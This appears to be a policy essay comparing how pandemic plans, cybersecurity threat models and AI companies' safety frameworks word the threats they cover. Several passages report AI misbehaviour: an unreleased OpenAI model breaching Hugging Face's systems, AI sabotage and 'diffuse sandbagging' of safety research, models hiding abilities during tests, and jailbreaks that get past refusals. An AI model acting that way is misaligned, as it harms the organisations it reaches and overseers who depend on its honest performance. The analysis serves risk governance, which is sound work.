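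Planning for the worst case makes sense for quantities. A country with enough hospital beds and masks for the worst case also has enough for a milder one. It works less well for kinds of capability, because a milder case may need one that the worst case does not. The old flu scenario involved far more deaths than the SARS-like one, but only the response to the SARS-like one relied on contact tracing. The July progress list in the Cabinet Office's *UK Government UK COVID-19 Inquiry Response* (2025) marked the recommendation on simpler government structures as closed, but not the one on risk assessment.

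The UK government's *Pandemic Preparedness Strategy* (2026) replaced the 2011 flu strategy in March 2026. For England, it promises response plans for all five routes of transmission, contact tracing that can expand, and diagnostic tests for the whole population if necessary, so testing no longer depends on whether a particular scenario requires it. Around £1 billion for health protection supports the strategy. National Health Executive reports that the government will also stockpile laboratory equipment and testing chemicals, and draft an "All Pandemic Hazards Bill" with legal options for different pathogens.

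Some of the money goes directly to research. In 2025, the health department committed £80 million to research units covering infectious diseases and emergencies, each with a pandemic preparedness theme. The units' choice of what to investigate will determine whether this broad label leads to different studies than a narrower one would.

The first large test was Exercise Pegasus, held on three days in autumn 2025. Its scenario was a new enterovirus from a fictional island, according to a ministerial statement on Parallel Parliament (2025). Enteroviruses usually cause mild illness but can lead to meningitis or paralysis. Unlike Cygnus, the exercise covered the disease's emergence and attempts to contain it, as well as later efforts to limit the damage.

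Pegasus still used a single disease. In *Pandemic Preparedness*, the health minister Merron (2025) said the lessons would apply to a range of diseases and routes of transmission. Officials once hoped the same of flu planning, but this time they have promised to adapt the respiratory plan they tested to the other four routes of transmission. Early findings include a need for clearer decision-making roles, particularly for local services. In January 2026, a minister told the House of Lords that a recovery phase would follow in the summer and a full report in the winter (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

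The government has also begun to assess sudden emergencies separately from "chronic risks", such as climate change, organised crime and antimicrobial resistance, which weaken the economy, society or national security over a long period. This lets planners include diffuse harms without describing them as a single event. But a drug-resistant infection can spread slowly for years and then cause a sudden outbreak, so the teams working on chronic risks and emergencies will need to share their findings, which the teams behind Alice and Cygnus did not do.

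## Do attacker models and lists of known flaws narrow cybersecurity work?

Cybersecurity has better records than pandemic planning of how people respond to a described threat. Analysts can count how many papers assume the same attacker and how often security companies write about particular victims, and they can measure how quickly organisations fix the flaws on an official list. Describing a threat attracts work on it, some of it valuable, but it is much less clear whether other threats received less attention as a result.

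### The attacker who may only make small changes

In 2013, researchers reported that a change too small for people to notice could make an image classifier mistake one object for another. An input that someone has designed to cause a mistake is called an *adversarial example*. To study the problem, much of the field adopted the same imaginary attacker, who receives a random image x with the correct label y. The attacker may add a change δ (delta) as long as its size stays within a fixed limit ε (epsilon), and succeeds if the classifier f gives the wrong label:

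> f(x + δ) ≠ y, where ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The bars stand for a measure of size. One common measure is the largest change to any single pixel, which might be limited to 8 steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255.

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) identified well over fifty papers on defences that followed these rules. The rules are appealing because they make defences easy to compare. If a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 test images correctly, and an attacker who stays within the limit ε can make it mislabel 300 of those, it scores 60%. Anyone can test a rival defence on the same images with the same ε, and a score of 65% would be an improvement.

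The shared rules also helped researchers catch each other's mistakes. A defence's score is reliable only if the tester has found the most damaging change the rules allow. Finding that change is computationally very hard, and a weak search makes a defence look stronger than it is. Later researchers searched harder and showed that 18 proposed defences were less robust than reported. Gilmer and colleagues see this cycle of claims and refutations as a reason to distrust the measure, but with vaguer rules, researchers might not have noticed that the claims were wrong.

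Gilmer and colleagues' main objection to the limit on the size of changes is that few real attackers would accept it. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over. People who stream a boxing match illegally can crop the picture, since their viewers don't mind, and spammers write their messages from scratch. The researchers looked for a real product whose attackers would need undetectable changes, and did not find a compelling one. The limit is also a poor measure of what people notice, because shifting an image sideways by one pixel is barely visible but counts as a large change.

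They also tested the best defence then available for images of handwritten digits. It had survived many attacks under the standard rules, but it failed every time when they allowed larger changes that left the digit easy to read. Many defences also made more mistakes on ordinary images, which would help an attacker who kept trying such images until one got through.

Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote both this critique and one of the papers that established the rules, disagreed with part of the argument. He thought the right trade-off between avoiding ordinary mistakes and resisting attack depended on how people would use the system, and that research on small changes could be useful basic science. He and his colleagues had meant the bounded attacker as a toy problem that would be easy to score, and hoped the solutions would carry over to harder problems. By 2018, the best solutions did little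 more than optimise the score and did not seem to carry over.

This is a good example of steering, since dozens of teams worked on one attacker partly because somebody had defined it precisely. The evidence that this work crowded out other research is weaker. Researchers had studied spam filters and malware detectors for years, and the new papers mostly developed without close links to that work. Many of the newcomers may have come from machine learning with no plans to study spam. Some also had other reasons to study small changes. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) points out that machines can match people on ordinary images and still do far worse on altered ones, so robustness is a separate measure of progress in machine learning.

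Unrealistic attacker models may also have led practitioners to ignore the research. *Ares* (2022) cites a survey in which most organisations had heard of adversarial examples but considered the subject "futuristic". The paper attributes this to the choice of threat model and a lack of tools for testing more complex attacks, though the survey result alone can't show how much each contributed.

### What happened when the limit disappeared

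When large language models arrived, researchers had a chance to try a broader threat model. They began to study *jailbreaks*, inputs that make a chatbot produce content its developer has tried to prevent. The attacker can usually write any input, and in some studies can also retrain the model.

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that the shift from image classifiers to language models has made progress harder to achieve and to recognise. Researchers can check automatically whether a classifier has called a cat a dog, but "harmful" has no formal definition, so they often ask another language model to judge. That judge can be wrong, and a defence that works similarly to the judge may score nearly perfectly without being effective. Companies also update their models without announcing it, so two teams may unknowingly test different systems. Algorithms found the strongest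 attacks on image classifiers, but people still found stronger attacks on language models than algorithms did.

The field moved on before solving the old problem. Rando and colleagues say that even robustness to small, bounded changes remains largely unsolved after a decade. Studying a narrowly defined attacker therefore did not produce a general defence, or even a complete defence against that attacker. It did let researchers find out that their defences had failed, which is much harder when the attacker has no limits.

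They recommend that authors say whether a paper is meant to expose a real weakness or to advance scientific understanding. For the first purpose, a vague definition of harm can be enough, because a demonstration is useful whenever the danger is plain. For the second, they favour small, formal problems. They also consider the opposite view, that the work has become harder because researchers are finally studying real security. Researchers could have invented bounded toy problems for chatbots, for instance by limiting the length of the attacker's text, but they mostly chose not to. A popular threat model can evidently lose influence when the technology changes, even if many people have built their work on it.

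### Whose attacks get into threat reports

Security companies publish reports on the hacking campaigns they discover, and academics and officials rely on them because there is often no other source. For *A tale of two cybers*, Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay collected 629 such reports from 2009 to 2018, and 71 from independent research centres. They checked how often the companies discussed attacks on civil society, such as campaign groups, activists and journalists.

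| How the report treats attacks on civil society | Commercial reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Main focus | 22 | 3.5% |
| Secondary focus | 30 | 4.8% |
| Passing mention | 30 | 4.8% |
| Not mentioned | 547 | 87.0% |

They attribute this to commercial incentives. The companies publish these reports for free but sell private reports and protection, so a public report is partly an advertisement. A good advertisement features an unusual technique, a famous attacker and a victim who resembles a wealthy customer. Activists usually can't afford the companies' services, and their attackers often get in with cheap, familiar methods. When the companies attributed attacks on civil society to a state, they named China, Russia or Iran in 35 of 40 cases. They traced the use of commercial spyware against particular targets in only eight of the 629 reports, although the independent centre Citizen Lab had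 found signs of such spyware in 51 countries by 2018.

These counts don't show how many reports there should have been, because nobody knows what share of all attacks target civil society. The independent centres can't determine that share, since they focus on civil society by design. Deibert also directs Citizen Lab, which gives him a stake in the argument.

The case studies are more persuasive because they compare reports with evidence about the same attackers. APT28, a hacking group linked to Russian military intelligence, appeared in 57 commercial reports, of which 15 mentioned civil society. Yet when one security company counted the targets of an APT28 campaign in 2016, activists, journalists and non-profit groups made up 36%, second only to the military. Another group had attacked Tibetan activists, but none of the five commercial reports on it mentioned civil society, even though one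 listed a web address containing "tibetnews" in its technical evidence.

Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay believe that such omissions have misled scholars and governments, and they cite the widespread surprise at Russian interference in the 2016 US election. This is plausible, but they did not measure whether scholars who relied on commercial reports chose different topics from those who did not. The problem also starts before anyone words a threat scenario. If the available cases mostly involve governments and large companies, a scenario based on precedent will probably involve them too, however carefully its author words it. Murray and colleagues prefer cyberattack scenarios with historical precedent, so their approach would have this weakness wherever the record is selective.

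Companies have since published more on these victims. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2024) cites Microsoft's finding that non-governmental organisations and think tanks were the second most common targets of state-sponsored hackers in 2023. According to Singleton's *Threat intelligence to protect vulnerable communities*, IBM's security researchers contributed to a US government report on protecting high-risk communities. Neither source repeats the original count, so it is unclear whether the share of reports on civil society has risen.

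### A list of flaws that attackers have used

Software companies and researchers disclosed more than 25,000 new security flaws in 2022, far more than most organisations could fix promptly. In November 2021, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, started the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, a public list of flaws that attackers have actually used. Federal civilian agencies must fix listed flaws by a deadline, while everyone else can follow the list voluntarily.

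Organisations fix listed flaws faster. *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (Edwards, 2024) analysed internet scans of more than a million organisations by the security company Bitsight. The median time to fix a listed flaw was 174 days, compared with 621 for an unlisted one. In *KEV Catalog Reaches 1000*, three CISA officials, Goldstein, Cardona and Beardsley, report a much smaller difference. Listed flaws were fixed an average of nine days faster, or 36 days faster on systems connected to the internet. The samples and measures differ, and a few very slow repairs can raise an average much more than a median.

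Neither gap is entirely due to the list. Nearly 60% of the listed flaws in Bitsight's sample were critical, compared with 30% of the others, and organisations would probably have hurried to fix many of them anyway. When Edwards compared flaws of similar severity, organisations fixed critical ones 2.6 times faster if they were listed, and high-severity ones 1.8 times faster. There was almost no difference for medium-severity flaws. Even within a severity level, a flaw that criminals are using may have been in the news, which could also have led organisations to fix it faster.

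Comparing organisations is more informative, because everyone can read the list but only federal agencies have to act on it. For critical flaws with a one-week deadline, agencies fixed 53.6% of cases in time, and other organisations fixed 34.2%. Agencies may differ in other ways, but the gap suggests that the legal duty leads to more timely fixes than the list alone would. An AI company's own list of threats might likewise influence its staff more than it influences outside researchers, who are free to ignore it.

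### Did anyone neglect the flaws that were not listed?

Many exploited flaws are missing from the catalogue. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023) calculated that an organisation that fixed everything in the catalogue in December 2022 would have dealt with only 5.9% of the flaws attackers were exploiting. Fixing the flaws included in Metasploit, a public toolkit for security testing, would have covered 14.9% but required about twice as many repairs. Of those repairs, 60.5% would have been for flaws under attack, compared with 53.2% for the catalogue.

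The list is incomplete by design. Tod Beardsley, who used to run it, explains the entry rules in a paper for the security company runZero (*KEVology*). A flaw needs an official identifier, evidence of real attacks that CISA accepts, some relevance to the federal government, and a reasonable remedy. The last rule kept out a Windows flaw known as BlackLotus, which has no straightforward fix and affects a component that agencies can't simply remove. Leaving out such flaws makes sense for a list of instructions, but a reader who takes it for a list of the worst dangers will miss some that were excluded because they are hard to deal with.

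It is harder to find out whether the list made people slower to fix everything else. The gap between listed and unlisted flaws can't show this, because it would widen in the same way if listed flaws got faster or unlisted ones got slower. A small delay could also matter if it affected enough flaws. In 2023 CISA added about 17 flaws a month, while the industry disclosed roughly 2,000. Imagine that one flaw in every hundred is listed, and that organisations fix it 40 days sooner but take half a day longer over each of the other 99:

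> days gained = 1 × 40 = 40; days lost = 99 × 0.5 = 49.5

Organisations would then be exposed to flaws for more days in total, but they might still be safer because attackers never use most flaws. Nobody seems to have published the obvious test, a comparison of how quickly organisations fixed similar unlisted flaws before and after November 2021.

The list has also drawn attention to flaws that people were already neglecting. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) compared the dates of patches with the first recorded evidence of attacks, which in most cases was the date of a listing. Of 455 flaws, 307 had a patch before that evidence, typically by about six months, 59 got one only afterwards, and the order was unclear for the other 89. For most flaws, the listing was a reminder to install a patch that already existed. An AI threat list may not have this benefit, because many of the named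 threats have no ready-made fix.

The MITRE ATT&CK matrix catalogues the techniques that attackers use, from stealing passwords to hiding files, and security teams often measure their "coverage" by the share of techniques they have rules to detect. In *How Does Endpoint Detection Use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?* (2024), Virkud and colleagues examined the rules in three commercial products and one public collection. They found that many techniques can't realistically become detection rules, and that two products can both cover a technique without detecting the same threats. A manager who rewards coverage may therefore encourage staff to write a rule for a technique that has none, even when another rule for a common technique would stop more attacks. The study examined products rather than how teams spend their time, so it can't show how often this happens or whether teams overlook techniques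 outside the matrix.

### Heartbleed and the software next to it

In April 2014, researchers revealed Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, the software that encrypted much of the web's traffic. The flaw, which had a memorable name and a logo, let attackers read passwords and other secrets from a server's memory. It also exposed how little support OpenSSL had. Steve Marquess, who handled the project's finances, wrote that OpenSSL typically received about $2,000 a year in donations and had one full-time developer.

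Within weeks, large technology companies had pledged about $3.9 million over three years to a new fund, the Linux Foundation's Core Infrastructure Initiative. Besides OpenSSL, its first grants went to OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to remote machines, and to a project that keeps computers' clocks in agreement. Naming one flaw therefore attracted money for other important, underfunded software.

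The money did not reach every important project. In December 2021, a severe flaw appeared in Log4j, a widely used program for recording what other software does. Volunteers maintained it for the Apache Software Foundation, which doesn't pay people to write code. The following February, Microsoft and Google put $5 million into another programme for open-source security, Alpha-Omega. Two years later, an engineer discovered that somebody had hidden a back door in xz, a file-compression tool that one unpaid developer had maintained for years. The attacker had posed as a helpful volunteer for about two years.

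The xz case shows that a funded project can still be exposed. The back door was designed to compromise OpenSSH, one of the first projects to benefit from the Heartbleed money. Some versions of Linux had connected OpenSSH to other software that relied on xz, so attackers could reach OpenSSH through xz, which lacked such support. Heartbleed was also an accident, and a funder who wanted to prevent another might reasonably have paid for code reviews. The developer of xz instead needed trustworthy help with his workload, and perhaps someone to vet whoever offered it.

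The response to Heartbleed did not clearly draw money away from Log4j and xz. They had little outside funding to lose, and would probably have had no more without Heartbleed. The label "core infrastructure" could easily have included both, but a broad label did not solve the problem because the fund still had to choose among thousands of projects. Encryption and remote login are much more obvious places to look for a security disaster than compression or logging.

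Despite the publicity, some organisations did not fix even Heartbleed itself. Edwards found that organisations met CISA's deadline in only 0.44% of the cases Bitsight detected. By then the flaw was so old that most of the systems that still had it had been forgotten. Beardsley expects both Heartbleed and the Log4j flaw to persist for years, because so many products contain the affected software and organisations struggle to find it all.

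### Audits without a list

In June 2026, CISA (2026) told federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws rapidly and put off lower-risk ones. According to FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for government use, there are now four criteria: whether the flaw is listed in the catalogue, whether the affected system is exposed to the public, whether an attack can be automated, and how much control or damage it would allow. Staff may therefore be able to leave a listed flaw on an isolated machine until they have dealt with more dangerous ones.

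The list had become harder to keep up with. Tenable (2026), a security company that contributes to Verizon's annual report on data breaches, says organisations faced significantly more listed flaws than the year before. CISA linked the new directive to AI, which is increasing the number of flaws people find and reducing the time available to fix them (Inside Privacy).

An analyst could also use the change to test the effect of wording. Agencies received the new rules in June, while FedRAMP gave cloud providers until 7 December to adopt matching ones. The analyst could compare how quickly the two groups fixed the same flaws between those dates, and check whether the agencies used the time they saved to work on unlisted flaws. Some providers will have switched early, which would make any difference look smaller.

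AI is also making it cheaper to search for flaws that nobody has described. In October 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites, issued emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had found them in audits using OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). The catalogue could not have led anyone to these flaws, because it lists only flaws that attackers have already used. Someone still had to decide to audit PHP, but cheaper audits let researchers examine less obvious software, including projects like xz.

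Finding more flaws does not help unless somebody fixes them. A volunteer who receives 50 reports from AI audits may have no time left for maintenance or for checking a new contributor. A much broader search for flaws could therefore still crowd out other work by the people who repair software. One way to reduce their load is to prevent whole classes of flaw at once. Goldstein and colleagues recommend programming languages that rule out common memory errors, and hope that a new entry in the catalogue of known flaws will eventually be a surprise.

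Some of the field's plans now combine measures aimed at named attackers with measures that don't depend on one. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranks what the field should do next by importance, with help from more than 20 leaders and specialists. A national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI systems came first, better sharing of information about incidents and threats came second, and research on using AI to write more secure code came fifth. The code research could reduce the slow build-up of weaknesses in AI-written software, whoever might exploit them.

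The agenda also recommends threat models in which an AI system attacks the computers it runs on, in addition to the usual outside attackers. This item ranked fifth for cost-effectiveness but was not in the top ten for importance. Sharing information about incidents was in the top ten for both, and it can alert people to an attack that none of their threat models include. Several people who wrote the agenda work for companies that sell AI security services, including the testing it recommends. Others work for RAND, a research institute, but it had independent reviewers look for signs of bias.

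## How do AI companies and AI laws word the threats they cover?

An AI company's safety framework sets out which dangerous abilities the company will look for in its models and what it will do if it finds them. The wording can determine whether the company tests for a harm and guards against it, and California can now fine a large developer for breaking its own framework. Most of the threats companies list are fairly narrow, though some entries define an ability precisely without specifying the resulting harm. The laws differ more, with California counting only disasters that arise from a single incident and the EU expecting companies to look for risks that are not on its list.

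### From scenario to safeguard

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) follows the usual steps of turning threat scenarios into capability thresholds. In one scenario, a novice with only basic relevant training wants to make a known biological or chemical weapon. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives such novices meaningful help beyond what they could get from the tools of 2021. It reaches the "Critical" threshold if it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can make a biological threat without human involvement once someone connects it to the right equipment.

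Experts have written test questions about five stages of making and using a biological weapon, from the first idea to its release. OpenAI gives these questions to a version of the model that almost never refuses to answer, since a determined attacker might find a way around refusals. If the model scores above a preset level, it may have reached the threshold. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the results and can ask for more evidence, such as a study in a real laboratory.

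If the group concludes that a model has reached High, OpenAI needs adequate safeguards before it releases the model. It can train the model to refuse, monitor how people use it, or restrict access to people it trusts. It also needs security controls against theft. The group judges whether these measures are enough, and the company's leaders accept or reject its recommendation. At Critical, OpenAI needs the safeguards during development too.

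The choice of scenario affects every later step. For example, a model that explains basic laboratory technique would help a novice a great deal but would hardly help a professional virologist. It could therefore cross a threshold written for novices while staying well below one written for virologists.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a case where the scenario also affected the safeguards. In 2025 the company decided that its "ASL-3" security measures did not have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Its weapons scenario involved large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which Anthropic thought was more likely to result from a jailbreak than from a theft. The few employees who might be able to steal the model therefore added little to the risk. If the scenario had been about a single foreign spy, the same reasoning would have made insiders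 one of the main concerns.

### Four wordings compared

The table shows how one entry from each of four companies fills the six slots of a threat scenario. The Google DeepMind and Meta entries come from *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study by the research group SaferAI that quotes both companies' frameworks.

| Slot | Anthropic: known weapons | OpenAI: known weapons (High) | Google DeepMind: theft of an advanced model | Meta: automated cyberattack |
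|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | People with basic technical training, such as a science degree | "Novices" with basic relevant training | A "threat actor" who obtains the model | Not named |
| Means | Chemical or biological weapons | Known biological or chemical threats | Using the model to reach more powerful ones | A chain of hacking techniques |
| Target | Not named | Not named | Society's ability to adapt to and govern AI | A fully patched company network |
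| Size of harm | Potentially "catastrophic damages" | Thousands killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | "Severe harm", not defined | A ransom, or theft of a company's most important secrets |
| Time span | Not given | Not given | Possibly long-lasting | Possibly short |
| Role of AI | Significant help | Meaningful help beyond the tools of 2021 | Faster progress in AI | Carries out the whole attack, cheaply or quickly |

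Anthropic and OpenAI describe nearly the same attacker, but only OpenAI quantifies the harm. Meta describes the target in the most detail but says nothing about the attacker. Although Google DeepMind's entry begins with a theft, it is the least like a film plot because the harm is a lasting loss of society's ability to govern AI.

The companies also cover different threats. Anthropic's policy has four thresholds: known weapons, new weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. OpenAI tracks three categories: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. Anthropic has no separate threshold for cyberattacks. Google DeepMind includes harmful manipulation. Meta's list includes widespread economic damage from "scaled long-form fraud and scams", which comes close to a diffuse failure because the damage builds up from a great many frauds, although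 each one has a culprit.

Some entries name an ability but leave open what harm it could cause. OpenAI tracks self-improvement because a rapid acceleration in AI could have severe consequences that are hard to predict. Anthropic's threshold for automated research covers sudden changes in the global balance of power, and the company warns that faster AI research could bring about all the other threats it lists "and more". An unknown failure could fall under either entry if it came from very rapid AI progress, so these frameworks are only partly lists of specific scenarios.

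Anthropic's entry on misaligned AI can also apply to slow harm, because it covers sabotage by AI systems, deliberate or not, that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) examines eight pathways for such sabotage. The first is "diffuse sandbagging", in which a model underperforms on safety research across many tasks, though no single task would have to go badly wrong.

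### Who builds the weapon?

The first of Anthropic's two weapons thresholds concerns individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds who make or obtain an existing chemical or biological weapon. The second concerns a well-funded team that designs a new one. Anthropic's example is a programme with millions of dollars and support from recent PhD graduates of leading universities.

Anthropic recommends that the industry guard against the first group by making models hard to jailbreak reliably and protecting them from opportunistic theft. For the second group, Anthropic wants protection that even well-funded and well-staffed attackers would be unlikely to overcome.

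Anthropic rewrote the second threshold in May 2026. The earlier wording is in the April edition, version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

| Part of the threshold | April 2026 | Since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | For example, a moderately resourced team with expert support | A well-resourced team |
| What the model must be able to do | Significantly help | Stand in for one of a small number of world-leading specialists, perhaps a few hundred people |
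| Size of harm | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
| Point of comparison | Not given | For example, a world with only the best AI models of 2023 |

In its notes on the policy, Anthropic (2026) explains only that the new wording was meant "to better track the threat model of concern". The old wording was too broad, since "significantly help" could describe anything from summarising papers to designing the weapon. Under the new wording, the test is whether the model removes the shortage of top experts that currently prevents such attacks.

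The change made the threshold looser in one respect and stricter in another. The new wording covers help with designing a pathogen that would kill about as many people as COVID-19, a harm too small for the April wording. But a model that halves the time a team needs to design a pathogen might have met the April wording and does not meet the new one if the team still has to recruit a leading specialist. Without Anthropic's test results, an outsider can't tell which change matters more.

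### When has AI research sped up?

The April revision clarified the threshold for automated research. In February, Anthropic had written that AI would meet the threshold if it compressed two years of progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate of progress in AI's overall abilities or the productivity of researchers. Anthropic said it meant the first.

The two can be far apart. Anthropic gives an example in which computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold improvement. Two years of progress in one would then be:

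> 9 × 9 = 81-fold

Researchers who get twice as much done might achieve much less than this, because experiments also need computing power and time.

Anthropic revised the threshold again in July. To count as dramatic acceleration, progress must now also be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate seen before AI made a significant contribution. Suppose AI used to improve ninefold a year, would now improve only threefold without AI's help, and still improves ninefold because AI does much of the research. Progress is twice as fast as it would otherwise have been, since two years of threefold improvement equal one year of ninefold improvement. This could have counted as dramatic acceleration under the April wording, but it doesn't under the July wording because progress is no faster than it was before AI contributed.

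Anthropic argues that a steady trend may well stay steady, and that the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement. This is reasonable for that purpose. But a company in this position would rely on AI for much of its research, with many opportunities for mistakes or sabotage. It would then depend more on the separate threshold for misaligned AI to protect it.

An AI company's threshold, like the resolution criteria of a forecasting question, can turn out to be a poor measure once events get close to it. The company can rewrite its thresholds whenever it likes, whereas the forecasting site Metaculus tries not to change the meaning of an open question. Because the company is also being tested against these thresholds, outsiders have reason to look closely at any change.

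Anthropic publishes old versions of its framework and a log of changes, so readers can compare the wording over time. SaferAI found that xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, but that the final version of August 2025 did not. The model xAI had released in July exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of hacking ability.

### OpenAI after Astra

OpenAI wrote its 2025 framework before any of its models had reached Critical, and expected to update it before one did. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described two developments that had changed the situation: a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might be Critical for cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that another unreleased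 OpenAI model had breached Hugging Face's systems, and that OpenAI was rewriting its framework, most of which dated from 2023.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the assessment on 1 September. Given suitable tools, Astra could find new flaws in a wide range of well-defended software and work out how to attack it without human direction.

The 2025 wording required OpenAI to halt further development of such a model until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. According to Axios, the company paused two weeks of training intended for deployment and kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold. The threshold, written more than a year earlier, therefore seems to have affected OpenAI's training, although the breach gave the company another reason to slow down.

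The breach did not fit neatly into OpenAI's framework. Most of the cybersecurity entry is about people who use a model to attack someone, but here the company's own model was the intruder. OpenAI does warn in the same entry that a model able to act alone for long periods might get around the company's controls. However, it had placed "long-range autonomy" among its Research Categories, which have a lower status than the tracked threats. OpenAI studies the abilities on this second list, but they have no High or Critical threshold of their own.

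OpenAI's later statements depend less on a list of threats. In September, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, ideally a *safety case*, an evidence-based argument of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. In November, *Managing frontier AI risk* organised the company's measures by stage: containing models during research, testing and monitoring them during internal use, and guarding against misuse and misalignment after release.

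Anthropic has made a similar change. For future models, its policy mostly calls for a "strong argument" that they are safe enough, because the company found fixed lists of controls too rigid. A company that has to argue that every training run is safe has more reason to think about unlisted dangers than one that waits for a model to cross a threshold. But someone still has to decide which dangers the argument must address.

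### Which harms pass the entry tests?

OpenAI tracks an ability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria, which draw partly on Meta's framework. SaferAI credits both companies with these criteria. The criteria would exclude many diffuse failures, though not always for the same reason.

| Criterion | What it requires | A harm it would probably exclude | A diffuse failure that could pass |
|---|---|---|---|
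| Plausible | A causal pathway that somebody can identify | Any unknown failure | Gradual loss of control, which Chin describes step by step |
| Measurable | Tests of a model's abilities that closely track the harm | Hospital outages after years of unread AI-written code | Mass fraud, if tests can measure how well a model deceives people |
| Severe | Thousands killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | A decline in public debate that nobody can express in deaths or dollars | Outages that kill thousands of people in total |
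| Net new | An outcome that people could not achieve, as described, with the tools of 2021 | A slow rise in ordinary software failures | Fraud on a scale that was previously impossible |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel at once, or that nobody can feasibly remedy | Job losses that governments could offset over several years | Dependence on AI that society can no longer undo |

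The measurability criterion is probably the hardest for diffuse failures to meet. OpenAI tests what a model can do, but the harm from unread code depends mostly on how many firms use it, how carefully they check it, and how many hospitals share the same components, so two equally capable models could have very different effects. A company could collect data on how customers use its models, but that would not test what the models can do.

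The last criterion excludes fewer slow harms than it seems to. Because of the word "or", it covers a harm that takes decades if there is no feasible way to repair it. But people may not know whether a slow harm is repairable until late in the process. Dependence on AI, for example, would look reversible in its early years, so a company could reasonably exclude it when action would be easiest.

A risk has to pass all five tests. If a diffuse failure had an independent 60% chance of passing each test, it would have about an 8% chance of passing all five (0.6⁵). The real chances are unknown and probably not independent, but several moderately demanding tests can still be very hard to pass together.

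OpenAI removed persuasion as a tracked category in 2025, explaining that many of the challenges need solutions "at a systemic or societal level" and that the category did not fit its criteria. It did not say which criteria persuasion failed. The company continued to ban the use of its products to manipulate political views and to study how persuasive its models are. Google DeepMind, by contrast, kept manipulation in its framework.

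In 2025, OpenAI also made nuclear and radiological threats a Research Category and planned to consult the US government about them. It explained that nobody can fully study the risk outside a classified setting, and that attackers would need rare materials and equipment. The criteria can therefore exclude even a specific, dramatic threat if a company has no good way to test for it.

There is a good case for strict criteria, because a tracked category can stop a release or halt a model's development. OpenAI therefore needs a way to tell when a model has become dangerous and when its safeguards are good enough. A safeguard such as encrypting the model can't repair public debate. OpenAI also argues that its high bar for severity helps the worst risks get the attention they deserve.

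OpenAI's Research Categories are for risks that are not ready for this treatment, and the company promises to develop threat models and tests for them. In 2025 there were five: long-range autonomy, hiding abilities during tests, autonomous replication, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological threats. All five concern the behaviour of an AI system or the making of a weapon, and like the first list, this one includes no slow social or economic harms.

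### How Anthropic chooses

Anthropic uses looser criteria, which it explained in an appendix to its February 2026 Risk Report. It gives priority to threats that are likely, could cause great damage, and in which AI clearly adds to the risk from other causes. It gives lower priority to attacks that have been rare or caused little damage in the past, unless there is a specific reason to expect AI to change that.

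For the first criterion, Anthropic sometimes estimates *expected damage*, which is the sum of each possible harm's size multiplied by its probability. A 1% chance of a million deaths and a 50% chance of 20,000 deaths both come to 10,000 expected deaths. A diffuse failure that is likely but moderately harmful could therefore rank alongside an unlikely catastrophe. In practice, the policy might exclude such a failure, because Anthropic reserves it for the most severe harms, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". A diffuse failure could still count as destabilization.

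The historical check keeps Anthropic from wasting effort on far-fetched plots. But like Murray and colleagues' preference for cyberattacks with precedents, it can miss threats that have no history because the technology that would cause them is new. The exception for specific reasons helps only if someone has already thought of such a reason.

Anthropic also considers whether work on one threat would help with others, and whether a threat would come with much warning. It focuses more on prevention when warning signs are hard to detect and act on. This tends to favour work on preventing sudden attacks, although a slow harm can also be hard to notice if each step looks normal.

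The company's main argument for a short list is that deep work on a few risks is more likely to produce robust safeguards than shallow work on many, and that these safeguards will often be useful against other risks. The second claim is plausible for monitoring systems and protection against theft, which could help against many threats, but less plausible for a filter that recognises questions about pathogens.

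The same appendix mentions Anthropic's research on subjects outside the policy's short list, such as jobs, child safety, political bias, cyberattacks, and models that tell users what they want to hear. The policy sets no thresholds for these subjects, so a bad result in one of them would not trigger its recommendations for stronger safeguards.

### What SaferAI found in twelve frameworks

SaferAI's study is the most detailed comparison of these documents. SaferAI scored 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each score ran from 0%, for a subject the company's framework did not mention, to 100%. The criteria fell into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. Anthropic scored 26%, 21%, 41% and 49% on the four groups, for an average of 34%.

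That was the highest overall score. OpenAI scored 33%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice found in the group on every criterion would score 54%.

Nine of the 12 companies each monitored two to four kinds of risk, chosen from cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Most did not explain why they had left others out, but Cohere said it excluded risks from autonomous AI partly because the research on them often lacked clear threat models.

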